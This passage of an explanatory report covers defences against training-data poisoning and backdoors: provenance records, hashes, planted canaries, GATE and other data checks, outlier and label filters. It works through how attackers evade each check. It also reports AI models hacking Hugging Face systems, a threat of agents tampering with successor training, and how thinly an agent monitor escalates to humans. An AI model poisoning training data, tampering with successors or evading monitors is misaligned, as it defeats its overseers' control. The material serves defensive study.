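Provenance records make this possible by showing where data came from and what became of it. According to its description on PyPI, the public index of Python software, TFX records each component run, along with its inputs, outputs and settings. An engineer can use these records to find every model trained on the 10 June batch. To find the attacker's other photographs, the company also needs the account and upload time for each sample. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting advanced AI systems from tampering,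 recommends storing source addresses and timestamps for web data and, for synthetic data, the name of the model that generated each sample. It also recommends logging every transformation, such as resizing or filtering, because a transformation can itself introduce poison.

### What a hash proves

A content hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. With a modern hash function, changing a single pixel gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The company can calculate the hash of Tuesday's snapshot before the data check, store it, and calculate it again just before training:

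H(snapshot before training) = H(snapshot at the data check)

If the two hashes match, the model will train on exactly the data that the pipeline checked. If they differ, the data has changed since the check, and the run should stop. A match does not show that the data is clean, because an attacker's photographs may already have been in the snapshot when the company first calculated the hash. The hash must also be stored where anyone who can edit the photographs cannot change it, or that person could replace both.

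Banerjee and Aarne therefore combine periodic re-hashing with storage where data can be written once and never altered. They want several people to approve any necessary changes. In TFX, new versions of a span should need the same approval, because later steps use the newest version by default and someone could add a poisoned version without touching the original. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend having several people approve each release and independently confirming that the deployed model is the one that passed the tests. The sign company may be able to have people approve every nightly model, but this is hardly practical for a pipeline that retrains a hundred times a day. Such a pipeline could still require approval for manual data edits and filter changes, which are less frequent.

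### Protecting the filters

Banerjee and Aarne describe two ways to attack a filter. An attacker can replace it with a less accurate version, or interfere with its development so that it never works well. An attacker who knows how a filter works can also design poisoned data to pass it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the method secret, requiring several approvals for updates, recording every change in a log that nobody can alter, and dividing knowledge of the filters among separate teams. However, people who cannot see the whole system work less efficiently and may build worse filters.

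Banerjee and Aarne suggest detecting a damaged filter by planting samples it should catch. The sign company could add 50 photographs with known backdoor patterns to each batch. If the filter normally flags 48 of them and one night flags only 10, something is wrong with the filter. The pipeline has to keep a separate list of these photographs and remove any the filter misses before training, or the test would poison the model. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the filter may catch familiar patterns and miss new ones. An insider who knows which photographs are planted can also leave just enough of the filter working to flag them.

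### Who can alter data or filters

Every driver with an account is an outsider who can add to the sign company's training data. Outsiders can also poison public data that others collect. The private data that AI companies use in later stages of training is harder to reach, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that users can influence some of it by rating bad answers as good. They consider governments the most likely attackers of advanced AI systems, and insiders moderately likely. These are judgements, because too few attacks are known to calculate a rate.

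Staff can interfere with a retraining run more directly. An engineer may be able to edit stored photographs after the data check, change a filter's threshold or approve a release. Senior managers may be able to override the controls altogether. Hashes and shared approval mainly protect against interference by staff, and they do not stop a driver from uploading poisoned photographs through the normal app.

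AI agents now also do part of this work at AI companies. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports figures that Anthropic published in September 2026, which show that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. About 30,000 agents were at work at any time on the company's most-used internal platform. The figures cover research and development as a whole and do not separate out the agents that could change training data or filters.

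An agent with such access could do damage by mistake, on an attacker's instructions, or in pursuit of its own goal. Banerjee and Aarne list the last possibility as a threat, describing a misaligned agent that tampers with its successor's training, but they think current models probably lack the ability. Later events make that judgement less reassuring. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Breaking into a system is different from poisoning a successor, but both involve acting without authorisation.

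An automatic monitor checks every agent action on Anthropic's platform before it takes effect. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. It also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, but only about 50 of them reach a person, so the protection depends almost entirely on the automatic stages. The most important figure here would be how often those stages miss a harmful action, which can't be determined from the number of actions blocked.

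### What official texts ask for

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems classed as high-risk to manage how they collect and prepare training, validation and test data, including its origin, labelling and cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data. Neither article prescribes a detector or a minimum recall. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

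In the United States, the comparable documents are voluntary. *AI Data Security*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with partner agencies in May 2025, recommends tracking provenance, verifying data with hashes, authenticating changes with digital signatures and controlling access. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology classifies attacks and describes possible defences and their limits, but sets no requirements for pipelines.

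## Data quality checks on incoming batches

Before training starts, the sign company's pipeline can check whether Tuesday's photographs look like a normal day's data. The standard checks look for accidents such as empty fields, broken formats and repeated uploads. They take little compute and need no helper model. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Breck, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue that monitoring data is as important as improving training, because errors in the data can cancel any gain in speed or accuracy. Their work at Google and a similar system at Amazon are the usual starting points.

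### Rules for single values

A schema can also limit the values allowed in each field. In the sign company's upload table, for example, it could require each photograph's label to be one of 40 known signs, its average brightness to lie between 0 and 255, and its upload time to be later than the time the driver took it. The bounds are usually loose because tight ones would reject unusual but correct values.

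*Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes Deequ, an Amazon system that engineers use to write "unit tests" for data, like the short tests that programmers write for code. Deequ turns each rule into a number, such as the share of rows that satisfy it, and compares the number with the required value. In an example about a video service, a priority field must contain either "hi" or "lo", but only 83.3% of the rows comply, so the test fails.

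Writing hundreds of such rules by hand is tedious, so Deequ also suggests some from a sample of the data. If a column has no missing values in the sample, Deequ suggests forbidding them, and if a column has only a few different values, it suggests allowing only those. A person then accepts or rejects each suggestion. If the sample contains poisoned values, the suggested rules will allow them too.

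A schema can reject invalid values, but it can't detect a valid value that is wrong. Schelter and colleagues give the example of a red product whose colour is recorded as "blue". A schema can reject "XL" as a colour, but it accepts "blue" because blue is a valid colour. An image of a stop sign labelled "speed limit" passes for the same reason.

### Missing values and duplicates

The completeness of a column is the share of its values that are present. If brightness is missing from 400 of 8,000 photographs, completeness is 95%. For a column that already has gaps, Deequ estimates a confidence interval from the sample and suggests its lower end as the minimum, which here would be about 94.5% at 95% confidence. This check is good at finding faults such as an app update that stops recording a field.

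Deequ has two measures of duplication:

distinctness = number of different values / number of rows

uniqueness = number of values that occur exactly once / number of different values

Suppose the company stores a content hash for each photograph, and a faulty app uploads one of Tuesday's pictures 40 times. The batch then has 7,961 different hashes, of which 7,960 occur once. Distinctness is 99.5% and uniqueness is 99.99%. A rule forbidding all repeats would catch this, but a rule requiring 99% distinctness would not. Neither rule would catch an attacker who uploads 40 slightly different pictures of the same sign, because each has a different hash.

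### Comparing whole distributions

A batch can obey every rule and still be unusual, for example if half the photographs are suddenly very dark. Comparing a feature's distribution with earlier data can reveal this. The drift measures described earlier work here, and another common choice is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the area between the two cumulative curves:

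W = ∫ |F_new(x) − F_old(x)| dx

The Wasserstein distance, W, is the smallest average distance the old values would have to move to match the new ones. If 1% of the photographs become 100 units brighter and the rest stay the same, W is 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is at most 0.01, because it can't exceed the fraction of values that moved, however far they moved.

At Meta, Shankar and colleagues got many false alarms from Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests and better results from Wasserstein-1. They attribute the false alarms to a few outliers making the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance large, which does not happen with the standard test. They appear to have compared 99 percentile values instead of cumulative shares, and a few extreme values can produce a large gap between percentile values. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the standard test. The Wasserstein-1 test was slow because it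 repeatedly reshuffled the data to estimate how often chance would produce such a distance, and it was impractical for more than about 10,000 features.

### Summarising each batch

A pipeline can reduce each batch to a vector of statistics and keep only the vectors, instead of comparing raw data every night. This saves a great deal of computation when a day's data reaches several petabytes, as it can at Meta. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), which covers the same system, adds that privacy rules can block access to old data. Keeping a separate summary of each batch also preserves daily patterns, so the pipeline can compare a Monday with each earlier day instead of one overall average.

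The simplest comparison uses a rolling window. For a statistic Q on day t, Shankar and colleagues give the acceptable range as:

(1/7) × [Q(t−1) + … + Q(t−7)] ± z × σ(Q(t−1), …, Q(t−7))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the last seven values, and z is the number of standard deviations the operator will tolerate. Suppose the share of photographs with the label "speed limit" was 20.7%, 20.6%, 20.2%, 19.5%, 19.6%, 19.6% and 19.8% on the last seven days. The mean is 20.0% and the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, so with z = 3 the pipeline accepts any share from 18.5% to 21.5%.

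The 80 poisoned stop signs in Tuesday's 8,000 photographs would raise the share from 20.0% to 20.8%, which is within the range. The attacker could add up to 150 without triggering the rule. An accepted batch also becomes part of the next day's window, so the range can follow a gradual shift.

Seven values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the daily values vary independently and follow a normal distribution, about 3% of ordinary days will fall outside the range at z = 3, compared with 0.3% if the true mean and standard deviation were known. That is about one false alarm a month for a single statistic, or about 600 a day for 20,000 features with one statistic each.

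Weekly patterns can also make the rule too loose. Suppose speed limit signs normally make up 20% of weekday photographs and 26% of weekend ones, when people drive further. The seven-day mean is then 21.7%, the standard deviation is 2.9 points, and the rule accepts anything from 12.9% to 30.5%. A batch with 30% speed limit signs would pass, although the normal share is never above 26%.

### Comparing a batch with its nearest neighbours

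Comparing a batch with the most similar earlier days avoids this problem. Redyuk, Markl and Schelter (2020) observed in *Towards Unsupervised Data Quality Validation on Dynamic Data* that existing checks needed expert rules or hand-labelled examples, although expert knowledge is often incomplete and data changes. They proposed an approach that needed neither rules nor labelled examples.

Shankar and colleagues used a 2021 version of this work as their baseline. It computes seven statistics for each feature: completeness, number of different values, share of the most frequent value, minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. It joins these into one vector for the batch and flags the batch as anomalous if the vector is far from even its nearest neighbours among earlier batches. In the weekly example, a normal Sunday is close to previous Sundays and passes, while the batch with 30% speed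 limit signs is 4 points from its nearest neighbours and is flagged. A Wednesday with 26% would still pass, because the method doesn't consider the day of the week.

Shankar and colleagues found a fault in how the baseline rescales the statistics. It scales each batch's vector of statistics so that the smallest entry is 0 and the largest is 1. In their example, the mean of one feature falls from 284,448 to 300 while the mean of another stays at 1,993. After rescaling, the unchanged mean appears to rise from about 0.007 to 1 because it is now the largest entry. An engineer responding to the alarm would investigate the wrong feature.

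*Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) describes another way to avoid writing rules by hand. Its method learns constraints from past batches and accounts for the statistical properties of each measure. In tests on 2,000 production pipelines, it did substantially better than several commercial tools and more than ten anomaly detection methods, and it could work with as little as seven days of history. The tests concerned data quality, so they don't show how much deliberately poisoned data it would detect.

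### How GATE reduces false alarms

The completeness alerts that Meta's engineers silenced usually applied one limit to every feature, but the best limit varied greatly between datasets. Some engineers spent months adjusting it. One bug could also set off many alarms. For example, a dataset might record separately whether a user watched 1, 2 or 5 seconds of a video, and a fault in the video player would affect all three features. Other alarms were for features that mattered so little to the model that breaking them did no harm.

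GATE, the method Shankar and colleagues developed in response, first groups correlated features. It calculates how strongly each pair of features varies together from about a month of batch summaries, which avoids processing the raw data. It then applies spectral clustering, an algorithm that divides a network into closely connected groups.

It then calculates six statistics for each feature in the new batch: completeness, mean, standard deviation, number of different values, share of the most frequent value, and Wasserstein-1 distance from the previous batch. So that it can compare them, it converts each statistic to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from its recent average:

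z = (Q(t) − average of the last seven values) / σ(last seven values)

GATE averages the absolute z-scores within each cluster. If a bug moves the means of all 12 features in a cluster by 4 standard deviations, the cluster's score for the mean is 4. If only one feature moves that far and the other 11 have typical scores of 0.8, the average is (4 + 11 × 0.8) / 12, or about 1.1. A single unusual feature therefore has little effect on the score, which prevents many false alarms.

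With v clusters, these averages represent each batch as a vector of 6v numbers. GATE measures the distance between the new batch's vector and those of the most similar earlier batches, excluding any that caused performance to drop, and raises an alarm if the average distance is unusually large. Engineers can then look up which clusters and features changed most. In the case where engineers could not find the fault among more than 10,000 features, the most anomalous cluster contained many audio features, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

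### The Instagram case study

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on the two Instagram pipelines mentioned earlier, which predict whether a user will click on recommended media. The data came from the summer of 2022 and had at least 20,000 features. A day counted as a failure if the model's loss rose too far, its predicted probabilities became too inaccurate, or users clicked much less than in the previous week. Because engineers wanted to catch most failures, the main measure was precision at 90% recall, the share of alarms that are correct when the threshold is set to catch 90% of failures.

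The best of Meta's methods had, on average, 2.9 times the precision of the nearest-neighbour baseline on the pipeline with fewer failures and 1.3 times on the other. The reported average gain of 2.1 is the mean of these two figures. GATE had the highest precision at every failure level on both pipelines, although a Wasserstein-1 test sometimes equalled it. When Shankar and colleagues averaged precision over all thresholds, the best method scored 2.3 times as high as the baseline on the first pipeline, but GATE scored about 10% lower than the baseline on the second.

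These figures are based on very few failures. Under the strictest definition, the first pipeline failed on only about five days, so a method had to catch all five to reach 90% recall. Its precision would then be 100% with no false alarms and 50% with five, so a few days could account for a twofold difference in precision. The advantage on the first pipeline is still plausible, because grouping correlated features removes a known cause of false alarms.

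Once it has grouped the features, GATE takes about 5 seconds to score a batch, but it needs at least a week of data before its alarms are useful. In the conference paper, Shankar and colleagues compare GATE with four earlier approaches, including those of Breck and Schelter, and rate only GATE as having both high precision and high recall. This is the developers' own assessment, and it concerns accidental failures.

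### What these checks catch when someone poisons the data

Quality checks can catch crude attacks, including indiscriminate poisoning, which often requires large changes to the data. In Schelter and colleagues' example for the video service, the operator gets a warning when the number of new rows is more than 3 standard deviations from its past mean, and an error when it is more than 4. If the sign company normally receives 8,000 photographs a day with a standard deviation of 300, it would get a warning above 8,900 and an error above 9,200. An attacker who uploads 5,000 extra pictures would set off both. A schema stops files in the wrong format, a duplicate check stops thousands of identical copies, and the rolling rule stops large changes in a label's share.

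A backdoor can need far fewer samples. Suppose a payment company retrains its fraud model every day on 1,000,000 card payments. Criminals use their own cards to make 50 payments that resemble their usual frauds, all for €377.77. Nobody disputes these payments, so they enter the training data as legitimate. The criminals hope the next model will accept frauds for €377.77, the backdoor trigger. The table compares a clean batch with one in which these payments replace 50 ordinary ones. The clean batch has a mean payment of €60 and a standard deviation of €80.

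| Statistic | Clean batch | With 50 poisoned rows | Standard deviation due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rows | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | not applicable |
| Rows that break the schema | 0 | 0 | not applicable |
| Mean payment | €60.000 | €60.016 | €0.080 |
| Share labelled as fraud | 1.00000% | 0.99995% | 0.010 points |

The mean moves by a fifth of its chance variation, and the share of fraud moves by much less. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance can change by at most 50 / 1,000,000 = 0.00005, while chance alone typically produces a distance of about 0.0009 from a fixed reference distribution. Checking the most frequent amount doesn't help either, because thousands of customers pay round sums such as €10.

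More generally, suppose an attacker replaces k of the N rows in a batch with rows whose values lie d standard deviations above a feature's mean. Measured in standard deviations of the batch mean, the shift is:

shift = k × d / √N

For the 50 payments, d is about 4 and the shift is 50 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.2. To move the mean by 3 standard deviations, the criminals would need about 750 such payments. The number they can hide grows with the square root of the batch size, so an attack that needs a fixed number of samples is easier to hide in a larger batch. Real payments also vary with weekdays, holidays and sales, which widens the acceptable range further.

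GATE's averaging within clusters hides an attack that changes only one feature, just as it hides a harmless anomaly in a single feature. GATE also counts an earlier batch as normal if the model's performance did not fall afterwards, so a batch that introduced a backdoor would remain among the normal examples and make similar batches look less suspicious.

Checking parts of a batch separately makes small groups of rows easier to detect. Bylois, Neven and Vansummeren propose conditional unit tests, which calculate a statistic on a chosen part of the data and identify the rows involved when a test fails. If all 50 payments of €377.77 went through one shop with 400 payments that day, they would make up 12.5% of the shop's payments, compared with 0.005% of the whole batch.

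But the operator has to choose the right way to divide the data, and the criminals could use 50 shops. Each extra test also adds false alarms. With 100,000 shops and a false alarm rate of 3%, the company would have to investigate 3,000 false alarms a day. Photographs may have no useful column to divide by, since the sign company's upload table doesn't record whether a picture contains a yellow square.

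## Finding outliers and wrong labels in the data

The 50 payments of €377.77 hardly changed the statistics of a million-row batch. A detector that scores each sample separately avoids this problem, because one payment's score does not shrink as the batch grows. Outlier detectors measure how far a sample lies from comparable data, and label checks measure how well its label fits its content. Most of these methods use raw values, such as pixels or word counts, or representations from a helper model trained on other data, so the pipeline can run them before it trains any model on the new batch.

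### Distance from the class centre

The simplest outlier detector measures how far a sample lies from the centre of its class, which is the average of all samples with the same label. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, give the score of a sample x with label y as:

sphere score = ‖x − μ_y‖

Here μ_y is the class centre and ‖·‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. A filter that removes every sample beyond a threshold distance keeps only the samples inside a sphere around the centre. Koh and colleagues set the threshold to remove the most distant 5% of each class.

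The sphere rule gives every direction equal weight, although many differences between photographs have nothing to do with which sign they show. The slab rule measures distance only along the line between two class centres:

slab score = |(μ₁ − μ₂) · (x − μ_y)|

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose two features describe each photograph, and the second measures darkness. The centre is (0, 0) for stop signs and (4, 0) for speed limit signs. The table compares a poisoned photograph of a stop sign with an unpoisoned photograph of a speed limit sign at dusk, both labelled "speed limit".

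| Photograph | Position | Sphere score | Slab score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned stop sign | (1, 0) | 3 | 12 |
| Honest photograph at dusk | (4, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The sphere rule wrongly ranks the clean photograph as more suspicious than the poisoned one, while the slab rule ranks them correctly. But the slab rule would miss any poison that differed from clean photographs only in darkness. It also works better with two classes than with many, since the sign company's 40 classes form 780 pairs of centres.

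### Distance from neighbours

The centre of a class can be far from all of its clean samples. If half the photographs of stop signs were taken in daytime and half at night, the centre may lie in an empty region between the two groups, and a poisoned sample placed at the centre would have a sphere score of zero. Measuring the distance from each sample to its k-th nearest neighbour, often the fifth, avoids this problem because a sample in the empty region is far from any clean photograph.

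This distance is unfair to rare signs, whose photographs naturally lie further apart. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for that by comparing densities:

LOF(x) = average density around x's neighbours / density around x

The local outlier factor (LOF) is the average density around a sample's neighbours divided by the density around the sample itself, where density is roughly one divided by the typical distance to nearby samples. Suppose photographs of a rare sign lie 3 units apart, photographs of a common sign lie 0.5 units apart, and a poisoned sample lies 1.5 units from the common group. Removing every sample more than 2 units from its neighbours would discard the rare signs and keep the poisoned sample. The LOF is about 1 for the rare signs, because their neighbours are equally sparse, and about 3 for the poisoned sample, because its neighbours are three times as dense.

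Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) tested both scores in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. They fitted one detector per class to a small set of trusted data and chose thresholds that 99% of the trusted samples would pass. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, and moved each poisoned sample to where it would do the most damage. The table gives the error of a linear classifier on new data. In the poisoned sets, the attacker added one poisoned sample for every five clean ones.

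| Training data | No filter | Fifth-neighbour distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails, clean | 11.2% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| Spam emails, poisoned | 19.5% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s, clean | 3.7% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s, poisoned | 39.1% | 7.0% | 7.9% |

The filters undid the attack on the spam data and most of the attack on the digits. This test favoured the filters, however, because the attack was not designed to avoid detection and so produced extreme samples. When the attacker instead flipped labels at random in the spam data, the error rose only to 18.0%, but filtering lowered it no further than 14.9%. An email with a false label still has the content of a normal email, so it lies closer to clean data than a sample designed for maximum damage does.

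### Reconstructing a sample

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a sample into a short vector and then tries to reconstruct the sample from it. After training on mostly clean data, it reconstructs ordinary samples well and unusual ones badly, so the difference between a sample and its reconstruction can serve as an outlier score. That difference ignores labels. Razmi and Xiong (2021), in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore combine it with the loss of a small classifier:

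error(x) = α × reconstruction error(x) + (1 − α) × classification loss(x)

Razmi and Xiong set α to 0.66. Both parts learn from the suspect data, but the classifier stops training before it has time to learn the poisoned labels. The researchers fit two bell curves to the scores rather than choosing a threshold, and remove the samples in the higher-scoring group.

Their tests imitate a retraining pipeline. They made 60 batches of 100 training samples and added as many as 10 poisoned samples to most of them, then trained the detector on 50 batches and used it to filter the other 10. The data came from pairs of classes in three image collections, such as 4s and 0s, aeroplanes and cars, or sandals and trainers. On the 4s and 0s, models trained on the filtered data almost matched the original accuracy of 99% under every attack they tried, and the detector did better than a sphere rule. On aeroplanes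 and cars, they raised the share of poisoned data to 30% and report similar results.

These tests covered only two-class problems and did not include backdoors. A small backdoor trigger would be hard for this method to detect. If a yellow square covers 25 of a photograph's 10,000 pixels and the autoencoder gets all 25 completely wrong, the average error per pixel rises by at most 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1. If ordinary photographs have errors between 0.02 and 0.04, that increase is too small to notice. Fitting two bell curves can also divide a batch into two groups even if it contains no poison.

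### Why outlier filters miss poison

A filter that learns what is normal from the suspect data also learns from the poisoned samples. In a large class, adding 3 poisoned samples to every 100 clean ones moves the centre of the class only about 3% of the way towards the poisoned samples. In a small class with 50 clean samples, adding 5 poisoned ones moves it 9% of the way.

A threshold that removes a fixed share of the data is easier to manipulate. If the pipeline always removes the most distant 5% of each class, an attacker can upload enough absurd pictures to fill that 5%, and less extreme poison will stay in. It also removes 5% of the data when there is no attack, and much of that will be rare but legitimate pictures, such as those of signs covered in snow.

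Distances also become less informative as the number of features grows. A photograph in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values. If these varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, nearly every clean photograph would lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre. Changing one value by 10 standard deviations would be obvious to anyone checking that value alone, but it would add less than 1 unit to the distance, and about a tenth of clean photographs would still lie further out. Any two clean photographs would be about 78 units apart, so the nearest neighbour would be only slightly nearer than the rest. Real pixels vary together, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, identify this problem and the choice of threshold as the main weaknesses of earlier outlier and neighbour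 checks. Representations help because they have fewer values and discard much of the irrelevant variation.

The strongest evidence against outlier filters comes from attacks designed to evade them. Koh and colleagues separately tested five filters, including the sphere rule, the slab rule and fifth-neighbour distance, with each filter removing 5% of each class. Their own attacks evaded the filters, although none of the existing attacks they tried could. With 3% poison, a linear classifier's error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, whichever filter was used.

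Their attacks exploited two weaknesses. Neighbour distances depend on a few nearby samples, so poisoned samples that lie close together make each other look normal. A class centre is so stable that an attacker can predict which region the filter will accept and keep the poison inside it. Grouping the poison need not weaken it. Koh and colleagues proved that, for common two-class linear classifiers with a fixed filter of this type, a few repeated samples can do as much damage as a varied set. An attacker can get past a check for exact duplicates by adding small random differences to the repeated samples.

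The attacker in these experiments had great advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the training procedure and the test data. The poisoned texts were only word counts, which might not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The results are therefore a worst case, and they concern general accuracy, not backdoors. They still show that harmful samples don't have to look unusual to a filter. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) describes filters as easy to break if they expect poison to lie far from clean data. For the sphere and slab rules, however, researchers have proved a limit on the damage, which a later section explains.

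### Comparing a label with its neighbours

A stop sign labelled "speed limit" may be an ordinary photograph in every other respect. Label checks look for this mismatch, usually by comparing a sample's label with those of its k nearest neighbours:

disagreement = (neighbours with a different label) / k

Suppose an attacker has uploaded 40 images of stop signs with yellow squares on them, all labelled "speed limit". The table shows the check for one of these images in three situations. The pipeline flags a sample if more than half of its neighbours have a different label.

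| Neighbours | Labelled "stop" | Labelled "speed limit" | Disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest 10, poison spread among clean stop signs | 8 | 2 | 80% | Flagged |
| Nearest 10, poison close together | 3 | 7 | 30% | Passes |
| Nearest 100, poison close together | 61 | 39 | 61% | Flagged |

Whether the poisoned photographs lie close together depends on the features. If the features mainly describe the sign, the poisoned photographs are spread among thousands of clean stop signs and lose the vote. If the features strongly reflect the yellow square, the poisoned photographs become each other's neighbours. The check would also flag the correctly labelled stop sign with a yellow sticker, because most of its neighbours would be poisoned.

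Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, use each sample's nearest neighbours to correct its label instead of removing the sample. If a large enough share of the neighbours have the same label, the sample receives that label. In their main tests, there were two classes and the required share was one half, so each sample effectively took the majority label of its neighbours.

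The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 samples each, from data on breast tumours, handwritten digits and spam. An attacker flipped the 20% of labels that would do most harm, which multiplied the error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively. With relabelling, the error returned to about its original level on the tumour and spam data and stayed slightly higher on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifiers slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels where the classes overlap. The method also needed trusted data to choose k, since large values worked better against heavy poisoning and small values when there was little or none.

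### Deep k-NN

A label check can catch some clean-label poison, even though the poison's labels are correct. In a feature collision, the altered photographs of speed limit signs have representations that lie among those of the stop signs, so their labels differ from their neighbours' labels. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) use this mismatch in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their method computes each sample's representation in the last inner layer of a network and removes the sample if its label is not the most common one among its k nearest neighbours.

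Tests of the filter on CIFAR-10 used feature collision attacks, with 50 poisoned images each, and convex polytope attacks, with five each. A convex polytope attack surrounds the target's representation with poisoned samples. All the attacks had succeeded without the filter. The table totals the results over 16 feature collision attacks and 102 convex polytope attacks.

| | Deep k-NN | Sphere rule |
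|---|---|---|
| Feature collision: poison removed | 799 of 800 | 395 of 800 |
| Feature collision: clean images removed | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Convex polytope: poison removed | 510 of 510 | 509 of 510 |
| Convex polytope: clean images removed | 4.3% | 9.1% |

Deep k-NN stopped every attack, but its precision was low. In the convex polytope tests, which used training sets of about 500 images, it removed roughly 21 clean images for every 5 poisoned ones. The network that computed the representations had also been trained only on clean data. If a nightly pipeline used the previous night's model instead, that model might have been trained on poisoned data.

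For clean samples to outvote poisoned ones, k should be more than twice the number of poisoned samples, which the operator doesn't know. Peri and colleagues recommend a value between one and two times the size of the largest class, but this causes problems when class sizes differ greatly. If there are 1,600 photographs of speed limit signs and only 50 of a rare sign, the correctly labelled photographs of the rare sign can never win a vote among 1,600 neighbours. Peri and colleagues found that protection weakened once the class under attack had less than 70% as many samples as the others. Copying samples in the smaller classes until all classes were the same size restored protection almost completely.

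*Bullseye Polytope* (2020), a later attack paper, reports that Deep k-NN missed most of the poison when poisoned samples outnumbered the clean samples in the target's true class. Deep k-NN was also less effective when the target belonged to none of the classes in the training set. In one test, the filter stopped the attack completely only when k exceeded 150, and it then discarded more than 70 samples, 45 of them clean.

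### Confident learning

Northcutt and colleagues developed confident learning to find accidental labelling errors. It estimates how often samples of one class carry the label of another. A classifier first gives every sample a probability for each class. The data is split into parts so that the classifier scoring a sample has never trained on it. The method then calculates a threshold for each class j:

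t_j = average probability of class j among samples labelled j

If a sample's probability for class j is at least t_j, the method treats j as its likely true class. If several classes qualify, it chooses the most probable one. It then makes a table that counts the samples for each pair of given label and likely true class. Suppose the average probability of "stop" among photographs labelled "stop" is 0.90, so t_j for that class is 0.90. A photograph labelled "speed limit" with a probability of 0.94 for "stop" is then treated as a mislabelled stop sign. If the table shows 60 such photographs and almost none with the reverse error, the imbalance is suspicious, since honest drivers rarely confuse these signs.

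Using a separate threshold for each class accounts for a classifier being generally less certain about some signs than others. But the method assumes that the classifier cannot learn the wrong labels from a pattern in the images, and the yellow squares are such a pattern. Even if the classifier has not seen a poisoned photograph, it may have learned from others that a yellow square means "speed limit", and it will then predict the false label.

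### Backdoors made only from labels

Recent work suggests that the choice of features matters more than the formula applied to them. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes labels but leaves the training images untouched. The attacker chooses label changes that steer training in the same direction as images with a backdoor trigger would. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with false labels on 1,500 of the 50,000 images classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when the trigger, a faint wave pattern, was present.

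Dey and Islam applied the same neighbour check to different representations. They measured its quality as the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats, the check scored 0.546 on representations from a network trained on the poisoned labels and 0.967 on representations from DINOv2, a public image model trained without those labels. It scored 0.995 with a network trained on the correct labels, but a defender who had those labels would not need the check. Training on false labels moves the representations of the mislabelled images towards their false classes, which hides the disagreement the check is meant to detect.

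The best detector in the ordinary tests was related to the sphere rule. It first recalculates the centre of each class without the 20% of samples furthest from it, then compares each sample's similarity to the centre of its labelled class with its similarity to the closest other centre. To test whether detection protected the model, Dey and Islam removed the same number of images (about 3,000) with each method and retrained. The table gives the attack success rate.

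| Check, using DINOv2 | Truck as deer | Dog as cat |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Neighbour disagreement | 8.6% | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| Comparison of class centres | 0.2% | 25.7% |

On the dog images, confident learning had a better detection score than the comparison of centres (0.959 against 0.951), but the attack succeeded more than twice as often after its filtering. The score reflects the whole ranking of 50,000 images, while a filter removes only the few thousand at the top. The dogs were harder to detect than the trucks because some dogs look like cats. In the DINOv2 representations, 265 dogs could be labelled "cat" without most of their neighbours having a different label, but no truck could be labelled "deer" in this way.

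An attacker who knew the method could largely avoid it. When the attacker chose false labels to pass the comparison of centres, that check found only 1.4% of them, while the simpler neighbour check found 58.5%. But against attackers who planned for one of the checks, filtering with either check lowered attack success by only 4 to 5 percentage points. Avoiding detection also weakened the attack. Its success rate after filtering was between 14% and 24%, compared with 94.7% for the unrestricted attack without a filter.

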